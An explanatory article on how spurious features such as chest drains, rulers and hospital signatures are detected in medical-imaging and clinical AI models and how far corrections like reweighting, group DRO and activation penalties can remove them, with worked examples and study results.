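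The largest recent test addressed a slightly different question, whether heat maps can be used to identify individual predictions that are wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from the NIH and evaluated 303,768 decisions by each, at the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On a set of Stanford images that radiologists had also marked, the hottest point of the better network's map fell on the abnormality in 57.5% of cases, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists' marks.

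They also measured how strongly each heat map was concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure to an error detector based on the model's confidence never raised the detector's AUROC by more than 0.011. In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heat maps reduced it to 50.3%. At the NIH, choosing by heat map was slightly worse than keeping every finding.

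These maps had passed the test with random weights, so they depended on what the networks had learned. They still failed as a warning of wrong features, perhaps partly because a wrong feature can be in the same area as the disease. A chest drain is inside the chest, so a model that relied on drains would produce a plausible map.

DeGrave, who led the COVID-19 audit, notes in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024) that teams who built COVID-19 detectors published only one to three maps each. Looking at more maps would help, but *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) points out that inspecting them one by one assumes that a person can see the cue, and nobody can see what reveals a patient's race in an X-ray.

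### Let the network sort the images

In Reveal2Revise, the framework that Pahde and colleagues extended, a program searches thousands of explanations for unusual ones before a person looks at anything. The first half of the framework finds the wrong feature and the images that contain it, and the second half corrects the model.

1. **Find outliers.** For every image of one diagnosis, a program calculates how much each of the network's internal features contributed to the answer. It then plots the images so that those with similar contributions lie close together. A doctor looks at the clusters that lie apart from the rest and decides whether the images in them share something irrelevant, such as a ruler.
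2. **Fit a direction.** The doctor marks the images with a ruler. Each image *x* produces a list of numbers inside the network, its activations *a*(*x*). A simple classifier finds the direction *h* in which the activations of images with rulers differ most clearly from those of the others.
3. **Score every image.** The score is the projection of an image's activations on that direction, *s* = *h* · *a*(*x*).
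4. **Inspect and refit.** The doctor checks the highest-scoring images that have no ruler label, corrects the labels, and the program fits *h* again. They repeat this until the labels stop changing.

Suppose a layer of the network produced only two numbers, and *h* was (0.8, 0.6). An image with activations (3, 2) would score 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6, and one with activations (1, −1) would score 0.2. The doctor would look at the first image and could probably skip the second. Sorting by score saves a lot of work in a collection of 25,331 photographs.

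In the skin images, the search found rulers, the planted circle and a cluster of plasters. An older version of the first step, which clusters the heat maps themselves, found the circle, which is always in the same place, but not the rulers, which can lie anywhere in the picture. Some of the top-scoring 1% of images without a ruler label contained rulers that earlier annotators had missed.

Searching for outliers can miss a shortcut that is too common to look unusual. Pahde and colleagues added static to half of the heart recordings from patients with a thickened heart wall. The affected recordings formed a cluster, but it looked like part of the network's normal behaviour. A chest drain that is present in 90% of the ill patients might well be missed in the same way. A related method, which describes the network's typical ways of reaching an answer, did reveal the static, so an auditor has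 to examine typical behaviour as well as outliers.

Unusual behaviour can also be medically sound, for example when a network correctly uses a rare sign of disease, so the first step depends on the doctor's judgement. The second step assumes that a straight line can separate images with the feature from those without it. The result depends on the layer of the network, and for pacemakers, directions fitted in the early layers failed. A direction can also mix two features, such as skin tone and the lesion colours that indicate cancer.

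A high score shows only that the network encodes the ruler. To show that the network relies on it, the auditor still has to add rulers to other images, as the team did with the circle.

### Combining detectors

Cajas and colleagues compared 13 detectors that look for a patient's sex, age or race in a network's internal numbers. Three raised an alarm every time in artificial data without any shortcut. Four others never raised one in the artificial data, however strong the shortcut, because they need information from training or from predictions, which the artificial data did not include.

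Requiring at least seven of the 12 detectors in that test to agree removed the false alarms. But this rule would also have missed the weakest planted shortcut, which only five detectors picked up. On real chest X-rays from Stanford, six to eight of the 13 detectors indicated that networks encoded sex. Without the three that always raise an alarm, the count was three to five of 10. An auditor who ran only one detector could have concluded that the networks encoded sex or that they didn't, depending on the detector.

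### Generate images that change the answer

Unlike a heat map, which shows which parts of an image a network relies on, a *counterfactual image* shows what would have to be different for the network's prediction to change. An auditor can make one by hand or train a generative model to alter an image until the prediction changes. Doctors then compare the original and altered images and describe the differences.

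Suppose a generator alters a photograph of a harmless mole to make the model more likely to call it melanoma. The mole becomes darker and its border more ragged, which a dermatologist would accept as evidence. If the surrounding skin also turns pinker, the dermatologist has found a possible wrong feature that nobody had to name in advance. A heat map could only have marked the skin, without showing that its colour mattered. A programmer might not know which of these changes should concern them. DeGrave argues that this work needs expertise in medicine as well as AI, and that earlier audits often lacked it.

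The generator can mislead the doctors, however, by changing several things at once or inventing details. *RoentMod* (2025), which edits chest X-rays to look for shortcuts, criticises an earlier approach for inventing details and for not having radiologists check the images. Doctors also can't describe a change that is too faint to see. The method is therefore best at identifying features the model may wrongly rely on, which the auditor can then test by changing one at a time.

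### Why no audit can prove that a model is clean

Auditors could once list every feature that a medical image program used. DeGrave describes the M1000 ImageChecker, which the FDA approved in 1998 to help radiologists read mammograms. Its developers programmed it to look for only two patterns, both of which a doctor could judge: clusters of at least three bright spots and groups of lines radiating from one point.

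Nobody can write such a list for a neural network, so an audit can test only the features that someone has thought of or a search has found. The original version of Reveal2Revise, in *Reveal to Revise* (2023), repeats its search until it detects no more weaknesses. That is a sensible place to stop, but it depends on what the search can detect. If an audit of the glaucoma networks had stopped after masking and heat maps, it might have found the traces of the cameras, but it would have missed the possible reliance on disc size.

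An auditor can miss a rare feature even if they would recognise it on sight. In the earlier example of three marked X-rays among 2,000, an auditor who inspects a random 300 has a 61% chance of seeing none of the marked ones.

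## Can a wrong feature be removed once it is known?

Developers can usually remove a wrong feature only in part. If they know the feature and which training cases contain it, they can often make a model rely on it much less. But the correction may also remove evidence the model needs, and a model that treats groups of patients equally at one hospital may not do so at another.

### Taking the feature out of the data

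The simplest correction is to delete the feature, as cropping did for surgical ink in skin photographs. Deletion often fails when something else in the data can substitute for the deleted feature.

Suppose the model in the chest-drain example reads health records instead of X-rays, and the developer deletes the field for the drain. Staff give a local anaesthetic before inserting a drain, so the records still show an anaesthetic for 95% of patients with a drain. They also show one for 5% of patients without a drain, who received it for other reasons. An anaesthetic is therefore recorded for 86% of the ill patients and 9.5% of the healthy ones, which gives this feature a weight of +2.20 when present and −1.87 when absent. Both are larger in size than the true sign's 1.39, so the sign still never changes the model's prediction, and the model misses the 95% of untreated ill patients who have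 no anaesthetic on record.

Images can contain many such stand-ins. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) attributes a hospital's signature in tissue slides to how staff process and stain the tissue, and to the scanner, image resolution and storage method. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (Zhang, 2025) notes that standard colour correction removes only some of these traces. The Dartmouth team had the same trouble removing the clues in knee X-rays.

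Balancing the cases also deals with some stand-ins. The developer keeps the feature but weights the training cases so that it no longer predicts the label. In the drain example, each of the 50 healthy patients with a drain would count as much as 19 of the 950 without one, and each untreated ill patient as much as nine treated ones. Drains and the anaesthetic would then be as common among the healthy as among the ill, so the model would have to use the true sign.

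If the model were retrained with equal total weight on each of the four combinations of illness and drain, it would be less accurate on the original mix of patients but would catch most of the untreated ill ones. The developer would need to know which patients had a drain and have enough patients in the rare combinations. If one combination had only fifty patients, they would carry a quarter of the total weight, and a large network could memorise them.

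### Weighting the group that does worst

*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, adjusts the emphasis during training. The developer divides the cases into groups by diagnosis and feature, such as ill patients without a drain. Training then reduces the average error of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over *θ*: max<sub>*g*</sub> (1/*n*<sub>*g*</sub>) Σ<sub>*i* in *g*</sub> *ℓ*(*f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>), *y*<sub>*i*</sub>).

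Here *θ* stands for the network's weights and *n*<sub>*g*</sub> is the number of cases in group *g*. The loss *ℓ* measures how far the prediction *f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) for case *i* is from the label *y*<sub>*i*</sub>. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all cases instead. The table uses the share of wrong answers as the loss.

| Error rate | Model using the drain | Model using the true sign |
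|---|---|---|
| Ill, with drain | 0% | 20% |
| Ill, no drain | 100% | 20% |
| Healthy, with drain | 100% | 20% |
| Healthy, no drain | 0% | 20% |
| All 2,000 cases | 7.5% | 20% |
| Worst group | 100% | 20% |

Ordinary training prefers the first model because of the fifth row, and group DRO prefers the second because of the last.

Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tried to stop a classifier from relying on medical devices, such as pacemakers, in chest X-rays. Devices appeared in 2,600 of the 2,860 images with fluid around the lungs, but in only 350 of the 3,806 healthy ones. The researchers trained a generator to edit each X-ray until the classifier's diagnosis changed, then used a separate network to measure how much the edit had altered the devices. This score fell from 0.76 with ordinary training to 0.22 with group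 DRO, a training method that focuses on the groups with the highest error. Accuracy improved on the rare combinations of device and diagnosis and stayed about the same on the common ones. The device scores are approximate because the network that detected devices had an AUROC of only 0.82.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the drain may still have learned to detect the true sign. If so, the developer can retrain only the last layer, which weighs the features, on balanced cases. This is quick, but it doesn't help if the network never learned to detect the sign.

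*SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version that also needs less labelling. An expert marks ten images for each combination of diagnosis and cue, and a program labels each remaining image to match the marked images it most resembles. A small added network is then trained to represent images with the same diagnosis similarly. The training gives the most weight to pairs from the same patient that differ only in the cue, such as X-rays of a collapsed lung with and without a drain. Finally, the researchers fit a simple classifier, weighting each combination of diagnosis and cue equally.

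One of the two tests closely resembles the drain example. About 98% of the training X-rays with a collapsed lung showed a medical device, and about 98% of the healthy ones did not. The other test concerned melanoma and rulers. The table gives accuracy for the worst-performing group and for the whole test set.

| Training on a frozen encoder | Collapsed lung: worst group | Collapsed lung: all | Melanoma: worst group | Melanoma: all |
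|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 35.6% | 63.9% | 0% | 98.2% |
| The same, groups weighted equally | 71.0% | 80.0% | 58.6% | 74.8% |
| SpurCon | 73.0% | 80.7% | 65.0% | 80.3% |

Most of the improvement came from weighting the groups, the simplest of these corrections. SpurCon's further gain on melanoma is uncertain, because the smallest group in that test set had 27 images, each worth nearly four percentage points. An established last-layer retraining method did worse than weighting in both tests, but it ran on a different encoder, so the comparison is not fair.

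The fall in overall accuracy on melanoma is mostly no cause for alarm. Only 115 of the 6,345 test images showed a melanoma, so a program that called every lesion harmless would also score 98.2%. The AUROC fell much less, from 0.863 to 0.848.

### Penalising or removing a direction

The second half of Reveal2Revise corrects the model using the direction *h* that separates images with a ruler from those without one inside the network. It needs examples of both kinds and access to the network's activations, but nobody has to mark where the ruler is. One method continues the training with an added penalty:

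loss = *L*<sub>class</sub> + *λ* (∇<sub>*a*</sub>*f*(*a*(*x*)) · *h*)².

*L*<sub>class</sub> is the ordinary error on the diagnosis, and *f*(*a*(*x*)) is the model's output from the activations *a*(*x*). The gradient ∇<sub>*a*</sub>*f* measures how much that output would change if each activation rose slightly. Multiplying it by *h* gives the change for a small step in the ruler's direction. Squaring the result penalises rises and falls equally, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty relative to the diagnostic error.

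In the earlier two-number example, *h* was (0.8, 0.6). If the gradient is (0.5, 1), the model's sensitivity along *h* is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1. If training changes the gradient to (−0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity falls to zero. The model still responds to both activations, but no longer to the combination that indicates a ruler.

The other method, *projection*, leaves the weights alone and edits the activations each time the model runs:

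*a*′ = *a* − (*s* − *s*<sub>0</sub>)*h*,

where *s* is the image's score along *h*, which has length 1, and *s*<sub>0</sub> is the average score of images without the ruler. The image with activations (3, 2) had a score of 3.6. If *s*<sub>0</sub> is 1, the edit subtracts 2.6 × (0.8, 0.6) and leaves (0.92, 0.44), which has a score of 1. No retraining is necessary. But if signs of melanoma push the activations in the same direction, the edit removes them as well.

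Pahde and colleagues tested both methods on four medical datasets in which they had planted a cue in one class. The first number in each cell is accuracy on ordinary test cases, and the second is accuracy when the cue is added to cases from every class.

| Data and planted cue | No correction | Penalty | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, black circle | 87% / 28% | 86% / 76% | 82% / 59% |
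| Images of the gut, timestamp | 97% / 62% | 97% / 96% | 83% / 92% |
| Chest X-rays, extra brightness | 81% / 44% | 82% / 79% | 72% / 76% |
| Heart recordings, static | 96% / 94% | 96% / 96% | 96% / 96% |

The penalty restored most of the lost accuracy with almost no downside. The heart recordings seem to have needed little correction because the accuracy figure covers 23 conditions, and only one had the planted static. For that condition, the false-alarm rate on altered recordings fell from 43% to 9% with the penalty and to 2% with projection.

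Projection did more harm on ordinary images. In an older type of network, it cut accuracy on ordinary skin photographs from 85% to 42%, a loss that Pahde and colleagues call *collateral damage*. Applying it only to images that seemed to contain the circle brought accuracy back to 84%.

Vision transformers, a newer type of network, were harder to correct. The penalty reduced their measured sensitivity along *h* to zero on all three image datasets, but their accuracy on images with the cue was still only 31% to 42%. The direction had probably captured only part of the cue. A developer who checked the sensitivity but did not test altered images would have thought the problem was solved. Penalizing the model's sensitivity to the marked pixels instead raised accuracy on altered skin images from 27% to 59%, but this method requires a mask showing where the cue is and cannot handle a change in brightness.

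All these cues were artificial, and real ones may be harder to separate from the disease. The tests also did not measure whether a network that stopped using the circle then relied more on the rulers and plasters in the same collection.

### Removing the hospital from tissue slides

The features that identify a hospital are spread through the whole image, so cropping cannot remove them. Zhang places a small trainable network between a frozen pathology encoder and two classifiers, one that predicts the type of breast cancer and one that predicts the hospital. Training adjusts the small network to help the first classifier and hinder the second. With the encoder UNI, the AUROC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.95 to 0.58, while the AUROC for the cancer type fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. More of the hospital signal remained with other encoders. With Phikon-v2, for example, the AUROC for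 identifying the hospital fell from 0.99 to 0.76.

This result shows that an encoder's output can carry much less information about the hospital. The study did not test whether diagnoses would improve at a new hospital, because the test images came from the same four hospitals as the training images. It used only 80 slides, and Zhang kept only the patches that another model had classified correctly and confidently. That selection may have made it easy to preserve information about the cancer type.

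Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested reliance more directly. They trained classifiers on slides from two hospitals, gradually strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis, and tested them on slides without that link. Accuracy generally fell as the link strengthened. They then applied ComBat, a standard correction that shifts and rescales each hospital's features to make them comparable. It lowered their combined measure of accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 comparisons. The average loss was only 0.63 points, but the effects ranged from a gain of 7.8 points to a loss of 8.5. One likely reason for the losses is that a correction cannot easily separate differences due to the hospital from those due to cancer when nearly all the cancers come from one hospital.

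Better data can separate features of the tissue from the effects of staining and scanning. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) trains encoders on images of the same tissue, stained in different ways and scanned on different machines. Because the tissue is the same, the differences must come from the laboratory or the scanner. The method needs no diagnoses, but someone has to prepare and scan the matched slides.

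### Correcting a language model as it answers

Most of these corrections require someone to name the feature. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) describes a method that does not, for models that answer yes-or-no questions about clinical notes. A program tracks which answer the model favours at successive layers. If the preference grows clearly stronger, the program reinforces it. If the model favours "yes" from early on but the preference does not grow, the program pushes the model towards "no". Otherwise it leaves the answer unchanged.

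The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on 16 diseases by changing only the patient's stated gender, which should not have affected the answer. The answer changed in 25.1% of cases before correction and 21.5% afterwards. The rate fell from 53.5% to 38.0% for high blood pressure but rose by more than three percentage points for two other diseases. The correction method fixed 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Telling the model to consider only clinical findings made more correct answers wrong than it fixed.

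Most of the reliance on gender therefore remained. When a developer knows that gender is irrelevant to a question, removing it from the question is a better first step than steering. Steering is more useful when nobody knows which words are influencing the model, but the researchers tested it only on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots.

### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

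In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether corrections still work on patients from elsewhere. They trained 3,456 models on one large collection of chest X-rays, using ordinary training and five alternatives that included group DRO and an adversarial method like Zhang's. For each disease, they compared how often the models missed it in different patient groups. With ordinary training, the miss rate for enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Some of the corrected models closed this gap while keeping a similar AUROC.

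The researchers then ran the models on X-rays from other collections. Models with a high AUROC on the original data generally had a high AUROC on the new data, but fairness carried over much less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnostic task and patient characteristic, models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair on the new data. In three more, fairness on the original data was only weakly related to fairness on the new data.

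When a model is used at a new hospital, its errors can rise more for one group than another. One model, trained to recognise X-rays without disease, wrongly cleared ill men and women at almost the same rate on X-rays from the same source as its training data. On another hospital's X-rays, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, a difference that no test on the original data would have revealed.

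Models chosen because they encoded the least about patients' race, sex or age had smaller performance gaps between patient groups at new sites, on average, than models chosen because they had the smallest gaps where they were trained. A model that encodes little about race has less of that information to start relying on at a new site.

Among models that identified X-rays without disease, those with more equal error rates across groups tended to have less equal *calibration*, meaning that the same score reflected different actual risks in different groups. This conflict is partly mathematical, because an imperfect model generally cannot equalise both error rates and calibration when a disease is more common in one group. Someone has to choose which matters more for the decision at hand.

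### One corrected model, or one for each hospital?

A developer can correct a model once and send the same version to every hospital, or let each hospital refit it to its own patients. To compare these choices in the drain example, suppose half the patients at each hospital are ill, 5% of the healthy patients have drains, and the true sign of illness is equally visible everywhere. Each table cell gives overall accuracy, then the share of untreated ill patients the model detects.

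| Ill patients with a drain | Original model | Corrected once by balancing | Refitted at each hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.5% / 0% | 80% / 80% | 92.5% / 0% |
| 50% | 72.5% / 0% | 80% / 80% | 83% / 80% |
| 10% | 52.5% / 0% | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% |

Refitting works well where drains are less common, because a model that ignores the true sign no longer fits the local data well. Where 90% of the ill patients have a drain, the refitted model learns the same shortcut. The corrected model detects the untreated patients at every hospital, but at two of them it is somewhat less accurate than it could be if it also used the drain.

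The example also leaves out differences in scanners and patients between real hospitals, and these differences favour local refitting. The second version of Epic's sepsis model, which allows local training, outperformed the first, but Epic had also changed the label and the type of model, so it is unclear how much the local training contributed.

It is still unclear from the wider literature how best to refit a model. Phuntsho and colleagues found 473 studies with controlled comparisons of ways to adapt large imaging models. Updating the whole network was not consistently better than updating a small part of it or leaving it frozen. Only 10 of all 705 studies in the review reported evidence on calibration or uncertainty, although a hospital needs to know whether conditions that a refitted model rates as 30% likely are present in about 30% of cases.

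Whichever approach a hospital takes, it should test the model on its own patients, separately for those with and without the suspect feature. Yang and colleagues used this kind of local data in their benchmark, an "oracle" that picked the fairest model after seeing data from the new site. A real hospital may have too few patients to do this well. If 90 of the 100 collapsed lungs it sees in a year already have drains, only ten patients can reveal the fault. A model that catches 80% of untreated cases in the long run would still miss at least four of those ten about 12% of the time. A developer can pool such rare cases from many hospitals, so it is better placed to remove a known shortcut, but setting the threshold and checking the result are better done by each hospital.
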